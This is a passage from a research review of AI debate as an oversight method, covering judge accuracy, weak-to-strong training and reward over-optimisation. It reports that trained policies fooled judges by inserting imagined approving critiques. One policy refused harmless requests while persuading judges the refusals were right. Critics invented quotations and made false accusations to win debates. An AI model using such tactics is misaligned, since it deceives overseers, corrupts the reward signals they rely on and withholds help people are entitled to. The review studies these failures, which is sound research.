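| Logic | Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 0.761 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.846 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.752 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 0.709 |
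| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 0.625 |

Debate clearly beats consultancy in five of the eight rows. (The update's text says debate had no effect on "the other two", but there are three other rows.) However, consultancy made judges worse at mathematics, apparently because the proposer persuaded them to approve wrong solutions. Against the stricter baseline of a judge who sees only the solution, debate helped noticeably in four rows. It gave gpt-oss no advantage in mathematics, and the weakest Qwen judge did worse with the full debate.

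Whether debate helps a judge seems to depend on whether the judge can follow and test a specific objection, not simply on whether it can solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the logic puzzles alone and gained a lot from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems alone and gained nothing. The tasks are different, which limits the comparison. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also found that debate suits stronger judges better. Its weakest judge did 6.3% better on average when the two AI systems worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

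Irving and colleagues expected a threshold too, and asked whether people are above it, since people tend to judge arguments by what they already believe. Recent experiments are fairly encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the accuracy of people judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

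Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life. By design, about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. However, the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not far above guessing. More confident participants were right more often. When the researchers pooled everyone who had read a debate on the question they were answering, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

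Model judges had mixed results in the same study. When the judges had no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The drop wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief about the topic, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. Good results with human judges may therefore not carry over to the cheaper model judges that developers would need for large-scale training.

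### Why approving a wrong answer does more harm

Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 for each answer it approves. On average, a right answer earns more than a wrong one by

$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

By this measure, the two kinds of error are equally harmful, because a one-percentage-point increase in either narrows the gap by the same amount. But one can do more harm than the other when the policy is often wrong or adapts to the judge.

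If a policy gets 10 out of 100 hard problems right, and the judge approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the judge approves 8 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If a developer trains the policy to imitate the approved answers, 69% of the training examples are wrong. Halving the share of wrong answers that the judge approves reduces that figure to 53%, while halving the share of right answers that it rejects reduces it only to 67%.

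Reinforcement learning widens the difference. As with the undetected lies in the lie-detector experiments, the policy can learn to produce whichever kind of wrong answer the judge always approves. But if the judge always rejects one kind of right answer, the policy can usually earn the reward with another kind, such as a proof written differently.

In Kenton and colleagues' consultancy experiments, a consultant that could choose its own answer convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so training on those verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. In debate, judges were much better at noticing when the stronger model had chosen wrongly, but somewhat worse at recognising when it had chosen correctly. That is usually a good trade-off for a reward signal, although neither Kenton's team nor Elasky's trained a policy on judges' verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward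 Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) later did.

A judge who rejects right answers does more harm when there is only one honest answer. If a system doesn't know the answer and the judge always rejects "I don't know", the system gets more reward by guessing. Irving and colleagues therefore want judges to reward a system that admits ignorance if it can defend the admission against its opponent.

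## What does a model learn when it is trained on debate transcripts?

In most of the debate experiments described so far, the judge was an existing language model that was not trained on the debates it read. Kenton and colleagues suspected that judges would do better with training. True answers make better training labels than people's verdicts because they can teach a judge which arguments tend to go with the truth, but debate is meant for questions whose true answers nobody knows. A judge trained on people's verdicts learns which arguments people believe, including some false ones.

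### Smaller models that learn from a larger model's debates

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained judges on true answers and then used the judges' verdicts to train a stronger model. They built on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and measured how far the strong models surpassed their supervisors. The weak model stands in for people who supervise a system more capable than they are. The method has five steps:

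1. The team turned each of four datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. They took up to 20,000 examples from each dataset and split them in half.
2. Two copies of Qwen-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, debated each example. One argued for its assigned verdict, the other criticised that argument and defended the opposite verdict, and the first replied.
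3. On the first half of the data, the team trained four copies of the smaller Qwen-7B to predict the true label from the question, the proposed answer and a transcript. Each copy read a different debate about the same example.
4. The four small models labelled the second half, and the team averaged their predictions. If they gave an answer a 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% chance of being correct, its label was 65%.
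5. The team trained Qwen-14B on those labels.

Only the small models take the transcripts as input. The final model scores an answer without a transcript, so a developer who used it as a reward model wouldn't have to run a debate for every new output.

Lang and colleagues report the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between a weak baseline and a ceiling that a method closes:

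$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

The weak score is the accuracy of a small model trained on true labels without debates. The ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on true labels, and the weak-to-strong score is its accuracy when it trains on the small models' labels instead. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the debate method recovered

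$$\frac{92.6 - 90.0}{93.4 - 90.0} \approx 76\%$$

of the gap. Plain training, with labels from a small model that had read no debates, recovered 44%. The first four columns of figures below show accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Weak | Plain training | With debates | Ceiling | PGR, plain | PGR, debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 44% | 76% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 51% | 69% |
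| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 30% | 57% |
| AnthropicHH (human preferences) | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 35% | 70% |

Compared with plain training, debates raised accuracy on all four datasets, by 1.1 points on SciQ and by 0.6 or 0.7 points on the others. These gains look larger when measured as performance gap recovered (PGR). On SciQ the whole gap is 3.4 points, so one extra point of accuracy adds 29 points of PGR. The results don't include margins of error, so some of these differences could be noise.

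AnthropicHH ought to be the most relevant dataset, because it records which chatbot replies people preferred. But every model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, even the large one trained on the true labels. The 70% represents a rise from 48.8% to 50.2%, so it is weak evidence about reward modelling. The format may be part of the reason. If a model sees one reply at a time, it has to guess whether people preferred that reply to another one it can't see.

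Nobody yet knows whether debates would improve on plain training for reward modelling, the hardest case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Plain training there usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, compared with more than 50% in many cases for the largest models on ordinary language tasks.

### Several debates worked better than one

Most of the benefit in Lang and colleagues' experiment came from using several debates about each example. A single small model that read one transcript per example produced labels that were barely better than plain ones:

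| How the small models learned | SciQ PGR | BoolQ PGR | CosmosQA PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no debates | 44% | 51% | 30% |
| One model, one debate per example | 50% | 56% | 39% |
| Four models, same debate | 53% | 59% | 39% |
| Four models, different debates | 76% | 69% | 57% |

Averaging four models that had read the same debate helped little, so the variety of arguments seems to have mattered more than the averaging. Adding a fifth and sixth model made little difference. Debates of more than three turns lowered accuracy, apparently because the debaters couldn't keep track of long transcripts.

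Consultancy transcripts, which argue for only one side, didn't help. When they replaced the debate transcripts, PGR was 44% on SciQ, 46% on BoolQ and 35% on CosmosQA, about the same as with no transcripts. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is a weak baseline, and here the consultant also made only one speech, while the debates had three.

An earlier study suggests that a small judge may need training before it can use a debate at all. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also used SciQ and Qwen models. The judge, a 1.8-billion-parameter chat model with no training on the task, read the final arguments of two 7-billion-parameter debaters and labelled each proposed answer. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the labels.

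Debate made the labels slightly worse. The judge was right 67.6% of the time on its own and 66.7% of the time after three rounds of debate. The accuracy of the model trained on the judge's labels fell from 82.6% to 82.2%. In one case, the judge had to assess "hydrogen" as the answer to a question about what organic chemistry studies. It rejected the answer on its own, but accepted it after reading a debate in which one side pointed out that hydrogen is abundant in living things.

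The judge did benefit from the larger model's knowledge when that model simply wrote background information about each question. The judge's accuracy rose to 74.9%, and the accuracy of the model trained on the judge's labels rose to 84.8%. Sang and colleagues suggest that such a small judge couldn't handle the long, conflicting arguments, and that the debaters followed instructions poorly. They also suggest that debate may not suit questions with definite answers, but Lang and colleagues' gains on the same dataset count against this. Lang's judges were about four times larger and had also been trained on thousands of debates, so comparing the two studies can't show how much of the difference came from training.

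### Training the judge and the debaters together

Lang and colleagues kept their debaters fixed. If a developer trains debaters to win, the judge faces increasingly persuasive arguments. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained a judge and debaters at the same time, starting from versions of Claude 2. Each question had two possible answers and was about a story that only the debaters could read. Each debater wrote one speech, with quotations from the story, without seeing its opponent's speech.

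The debaters' reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured their side, while the judge learned to predict the true answer. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A second judge trained on the same questions without the debaters' speeches stayed at about 67%, so the first judge seems to have learned something about evaluating arguments.

The researchers tested each version of the judge on debaters of many different strengths, so the rise reflects the judge's training rather than better speeches. Training also made the debaters more convincing, but stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate. This is disappointing because debate is supposed to produce better verdicts as the debaters improve. The judge also made many more mistakes when the dishonest debater was stronger, although training reduced this problem.

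A more recent attempt at joint training failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, in which an estimator assesses a prover's subclaims. Both systems started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Larger AI models checked the subclaims and supplied the labels. After every round of debates, the estimator trained to reduce its Brier score,

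$$(p - y)^2,$$

where $p$ is its estimate and $y$ is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. An estimate of 90% for a false subclaim costs 0.81, while an estimate of 50% always costs 0.25. The prover trained once every five rounds, with rewards for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct final answers.

The systems settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, rather than learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou conclude that training can fail to find an honest strategy even when honesty is the best strategy in theory. They argue that the models' small size isn't the only cause. But before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about what larger models would do.

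### Learning from people's verdicts

The judges above learned from true answers or from the labels of other AI models, but the judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) learned from human verdicts. It was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the two earlier studies of debates about hidden stories. The labels were the human judges' choices and their confidence in them, and about 10% of the choices were wrong.

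The training was meant to fix two faults in the original model. It agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time, and it was badly calibrated, with too many errors among its nearly certain answers. Training on human verdicts made the judge more accurate and better calibrated on both debates and consultancies. In the team's preliminary experiments, training had raised a judge's accuracy on debates from 69% to 74%.

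Calibration mattered because the judge's confidence became the reward for training the debaters. A debater, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, wrote two versions of a speech, $a$ and $b$. If the judge's average confidence in the debater's side was $C_a$ after debates with the first version and $C_b$ after debates with the second, training treated the first version as better with probability

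$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(7\,(C_a - C_b)\big).$$

Confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 give an 80% probability that the first version is better, and confidences of 0.99 and 0.01 make it almost certain. An overconfident judge would therefore produce extreme preferences from weak evidence.

This judge is a reward model because it learned from human judgements and its scores were used to train another model. It is perhaps the clearest example so far of a reward model trained on debate transcripts. However, it was used to train a debater to defend an assigned answer rather than an assistant to choose an honest one.

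The team kept the judge fixed while training the debaters, rather than training them jointly. On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate earlier speeches. The judge showed no similar gain with consultants. The effect is small, but it is the link between better debaters and better verdicts that the Anthropic researchers had failed to find.

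The judge seems to have learned to compare the evidence for each side, but not to make much use of rebuttals. Averaged over the stages of training, it was right 68% of the time after hearing one consultant and 77% of the time after a debate. It was right 75% of the time when it read speeches from two consultants side by side, even though neither had seen the other's arguments. Its verdicts were as accurate after debates with one speech per side as after debates with two.

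Arnesen and colleagues also checked whether the debaters had merely learned to exploit this judge's quirks. Debaters that won more often with the trained judge also won more often with an untrained GPT-4o judge (correlation 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that some of what the consultants learned worked only on the judge they had trained against. A judge trained on human verdicts can evidently still have weaknesses, and an opposing debater may make them harder to exploit.

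### Little new work on human verdicts

No study from 2026 appears to have trained a judge or reward model on human verdicts about debates. Some recent systems train on labels from debates, but AI models supply the verdicts. In *ARGUS* (2026), a system for checking advertisements against changing rules, one model argues that an advertisement breaks the rules, another defends it, and a third decides. *BARRED* (2026) uses invented examples to train classifiers that enforce custom rules, and two AI models debate the labels until they agree or run out of rounds. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compares AI judges with human ratings of debate speeches, but leaves trained judges for future work.

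The closest work uses critiques, which are like the second speech of a debate. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 blog post, describes a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on expert ratings of critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. The model gives a probability to each digit from 0 to 9, and its score is the probability-weighted average. If the expert's rating corresponds to a 7, training favours 7 most but also gives some credit to 6 and 8, because expert ratings are uncertain.

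After training on about 340 rated critiques, the judge ranked new critiques better, closing roughly half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test, the original model gave near-top scores to 29% of the worthless critiques written by AI models and 10% of those written by people. After training, it gave none of them such scores. The improvement held when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the judge hadn't just memorised the wording. The researchers haven't yet trained a policy against the judge, and they expect reward hacking to be a major problem when they do.

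These results suggest that a useful judge may need only a few hundred good labels, but people's verdicts on hard debates may not be good enough. Carro and colleagues have released data from experiments with 507 human verdicts, which other researchers could use for training. But about 42% of their participants' verdicts after a debate were wrong, compared with about 10% in Arnesen and colleagues' data. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote gave better results, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, but more than a third of the labels would still be wrong.

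A trained judge can also go out of date. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh et al., 2026) found that, in mathematics, trained judges were less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training and did poorly on answers from newer, stronger models. Adding new examples over time helped them adapt. A judge trained on stored debates would probably also need new verdicts as the debaters improved.

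## What happens when a policy is trained against a judge that reads debates?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train policies, but most experiments have only measured whether it helps a judge reach the right verdict. Training is a harder test because the policy adapts to the judge. The usual result is over-optimisation, in which the judge's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers rises at first and then falls.

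Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because measuring true quality with humans would cost too much. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised answers against a small model and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

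They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score, measured from the starting policy's level, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

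where $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods. A larger $b$ means that errors in the reward model do more damage as the policy drifts.

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak in quality at $d = a/2b$ under best-of-$n$, and quality returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. For example, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, a policy trained by reinforcement learning gains 1.36 points by $d \approx 2.7$ and has lost them all by $d \approx 7.4$.

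The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data both reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. That is discouraging for rare records such as shutdowns. Newer models may need less data, since a few hundred expert ratings were enough to improve the judge of philosophical critiques.

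At any given distance from the starting point, policies trained with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold score, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Methods with no separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits them well.

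### When the gold standard is fooled too

The 2022 models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and Gao and colleagues expected their formulas might break down once models could. In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues described something close to that in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. It scored answers to ordinary requests from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen models learned to imitate its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score straight away, while others also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The team then used each judge to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

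Most policies trained against the judges that didn't reason followed the familiar pattern of earning the top score from their own judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. The gold scores of policies trained against the reasoning judges kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

When the researchers read the answers behind this apparent success, they found that one policy had learned to refuse harmless requests and to surround each refusal with text that persuaded judges the refusal was right. It did this in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. The tactic also worked on a judge that had not been used in the policy's training. On a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, this small policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

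A gold standard that is itself a model can therefore hide over-optimisation. Testing the judges on stored answers gave no better warning. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8, and training against it produced a visible collapse. A 4-billion-parameter judge that did reason scored 85.9, and training against it produced the persuasive refusals.

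### Repairing the reward model as the policy changes

The most direct repair is to collect fresh labels on the current policy's answers and fit a new reward model every so often. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for $k$ rounds that each cover a distance $d/k$. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

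Retraining therefore adds $b\,d\log k$. Taken literally, the formula also implies that $k$ rounds can multiply the best achievable gain by $k$, which can't hold for arbitrarily large $k$. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get some of this benefit without new labels. They refit the reward model to the old pairs, but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the weight is

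$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write the first answer and twice as likely to write the second, the pair gets six times the weight. The reference point of the KL penalty also moves to the current policy, because the refitted reward model should be most accurate there.

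On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, a gold reward model rated the policy's summaries higher than the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training. Reweighting the reward model and moving the KL reference point raised this to 73.6%, but the reweighting may account for only a small part of the gain. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary training scored 59.6%, and moving the KL reference point raised this to 67.5% with the old reward model. One reweighted reward model brought it to 68.6% and a second to 71.7%.

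The small effect isn't surprising, because the team raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into about 1.007. They did this because the raw weights vary so much for whole texts. The method also assumes that the starting policy wrote both answers, so it doesn't directly apply to edits, where a person wrote the better one. And the reward model can't learn about a kind of mistake that is missing from the old data, however that data is weighted.

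Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for those missing mistakes. Their method, REFORM, takes a policy that normally writes good answers and steers it, word by word, towards good answers that the reward model scores too low. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, writes bad answers that the reward model scores too high. REFORM then adds these failures to the training data with corrected labels.

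Searching around just 5% of the original pairs made the reward model harder to mislead with padding, repetition and misspelling, on average, though it did slightly worse when the test capitalised harmful words. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Nobody checked each new label, so the method relies on the two policies to write answers that really are good or bad. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that it finds every failure.

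### Training with an opponent

Debate leaves the judge alone and gives it an opponent's objections to read. The most thorough test so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The tasks were problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Each round of debate had four steps:

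1. The policy, acting as proposer, reasoned in private and then wrote a solution.
2. The same policy, acting as critic, read the solution and wrote a short critique. It could also reason in private first.
3. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and decided whether the final answer was right. It did this eight times independently.
4. The proposer's reward $r$ was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was $1 - r$. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the proposer, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

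The judge had no access to the true answers, which the team used only to measure accuracy. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the policy's accuracy started slightly below that but soon exceeded it.

For comparison, the team trained the same policy with the same judge but no critic, and also trained it directly on the true answers. These are the peak accuracies on problems held back from training:

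| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The performance gap recovered, with the critic-free policy as the baseline and training on true answers as the ceiling, is

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 45\%.$$

As in the weak-to-strong experiments, the gap is small, so a small difference in accuracy makes up a large share of it. The ceiling also comes from a single training run. If the ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the share would be about 65%. The team estimates a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

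Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak as training went on, but with a critic it levelled off near its highest point. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so staying near the peak matters more than the extra two points.

Slower training might explain some of debate's stability. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, which the team needed to keep two players stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A policy that changes more slowly will take longer to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The paper doesn't report a critic-free run at the lower rate, which would have separated the effect of debate from that of slower training.

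### How the judge went wrong without a critic

To track the judge, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth. If $s$ is the share of answers that are right and $v$ is the share that the judge approves, the coefficient can be written as

$$\text{MCC} = \big(P(\text{approve} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{wrong})\big)\sqrt{\frac{s\,(1-s)}{v\,(1-v)}}.$$

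A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 63 of those and 6 of the wrong ones, for a score of 0.69. If the policy then learns to get almost anything approved, so that the judge approves 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones, the score drops to 0.20. Plain accuracy drops only from 87% to 72%, which understates the problem.

Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The proposer had begun to add text that imitated the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such text when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's own explanations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and mostly repeated the proposer's steps.

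One problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left on a pile after lunch, given that letter 8 of 9 was already typed. The proposer answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would always come next. But letter 9 might already be typed or might arrive later in the afternoon, and including those cases gives 704. After its solution, the proposer added remarks from an imagined critic who found no flaw, and the judge accepted the answer.

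Tricks like this carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skills did. The gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much smaller when the reward was based on the judge's verdicts than when it was based on true answers. Training on only a fifth of the data widened the gap far more with true answers. The team suggests that a judge makes similar errors on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy could learn habits from a few exploitable problems and use them everywhere.

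With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed steady for much longer, and the proposer stopped imitating its audience. But the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

### The critic needed limits

The critics were less impressive than the results. Some pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, and others quibbled over the wording of the problem. In most runs the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, because its reward was higher whenever the judge sided against the proposer.

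Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, won almost every debate and made the proposer's accuracy collapse. The team therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits worked about equally well, although critics limited to 150 words were more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The team thinks that without such restrictions, debate training produces a critic that exploits the judge by default. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

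The developers plan to keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic's conduct matters little to them. In their account of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie. But the same model plays both roles, so the deployed model has also practised misleading a judge. The experiment didn't test whether this affects its other behaviour.

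### A weaker judge and dishonest instructions

The team also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve problems itself. Without a critic, the policy exploited this judge sooner than it had exploited the normal one. A critique helped, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer helped further, bringing accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached with a critique alone. The normal judge gained nothing from rebuttals, probably because a critique had already kept it accurate.

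The arguments were poor. Against the weak judge, critics invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and proposers replied with accusations and text in capital letters. Debate can apparently improve a reward signal even when much of what the debaters write is misleading, as long as right answers win more often than wrong ones.

In another test, the proposer was instructed to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Its accuracy started much lower than usual but recovered to about the same peak, with or without a critic. When the critic was also told to mislead a weak judge, the judge became less accurate, but the proposer's peak barely changed. These results are encouraging, but the test was mild because solving the problem was the easiest way to earn the reward, so training taught the policy to ignore the instruction. A policy that had learned to deceive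 during earlier training might behave differently, which the team leaves for later work.

### Remedies that didn't help

Several simpler ideas failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions sped up reward hacking, because the judge chose for reasons other than correctness. Asking the proposer for short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper. Allowing draws in the debate, or using a fixed critic instead of training one, did no better than having no critic.

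The team also tested whether the critic would do better with rewards based on the true answers. The critic learned well when rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, but slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It could evidently tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the difficulty was in convincing this judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change.

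### A judge that learned to say no to everything

Another team ran a similar experiment with open models in 2026 and got a less encouraging result. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both debaters, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged their answers to competition mathematics problems. With this judge, proposers trained through debate became more accurate than those trained without a critic, but less accurate than those trained on correct answers.

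Meanwhile, in debates with four turns, the judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the longer debates, it often agreed with the proposer at first and then attacked in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

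Answers improved even as the judge rejected more of them, probably because training compares a policy's answers to the same problem with one another, so only the gap in approval rates between right and wrong answers matters. Suppose the judge's approval rate falls from 80% to 30% for right answers and from 40% to 5% for wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct work, but being right still raises the chance of approval by 25 percentage points. The proposer can therefore still learn, which it couldn't do if both rates fell to zero.

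These results come from one random seed per method, and the team put more effort into the debate instructions than the baseline instructions. They are best read as showing that accuracy can rise while a critic misleads the judge.

### Is it necessary to train the critic?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied a related question in 2026 without training any models. For each problem, it spent about $500 having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A Qwen model scored every complete debate. The group could then imitate training by favouring the solutions that still scored well after being critiqued, and separately by favouring the critiques that most lowered solutions' scores.

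They did this with best-of-$n$. If a solution has rank $k$ among $N$, with $N$ as the highest score, the chance that it is the best of $n$ random draws is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions and $n = 10$, the top-ranked one is chosen 18% of the time. Raising $n$ applies more optimization pressure to the proposer, and reversing the ranking in the same formula applies it to the critic.

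On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them win more often but made them less accurate. Adding a critic reduced or reversed the loss of accuracy. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and on visual puzzles, but lowered accuracy on the proofs, where letting the proposer think longer was more useful. Optimising the critic made no significant difference, so an ordinary prompted critic seemed to be enough.

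Google DeepMind's fixed critics had done no better than having no critic. One possible explanation is that best-of-$n$ can only choose among solutions the model already writes. In reinforcement learning, a proposer can gradually learn what a fixed critic always misses and exploit it on every problem. Best-of-20 also optimizes only weakly, with a KL divergence of about 2 by the formula Gao and colleagues used, compared with 10 in their largest test. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis covered only 28 problems, and the researchers say their method is too noisy to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

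### Why did one judge hold up better?

The two reinforcement learning experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Google DeepMind | The other team |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model |
| Problems | Hard for the policy at first | Mostly within its ability already |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or nearly 600 words |
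| Last word | Critic, except in debates with a rebuttal | Critic |
| Judge during training | Stayed accurate for longer | Rejected more and more right answers |

The word limit is the best-supported explanation for the difference. When Google DeepMind's team removed it, keeping the same models and problems, its own critics came to dominate the debates. But the limit can't fully explain the difference, because accuracy collapsed in those runs and kept rising in the other team's. Speaking last doesn't explain it either, since the critic also spoke last in Google DeepMind's main experiment.

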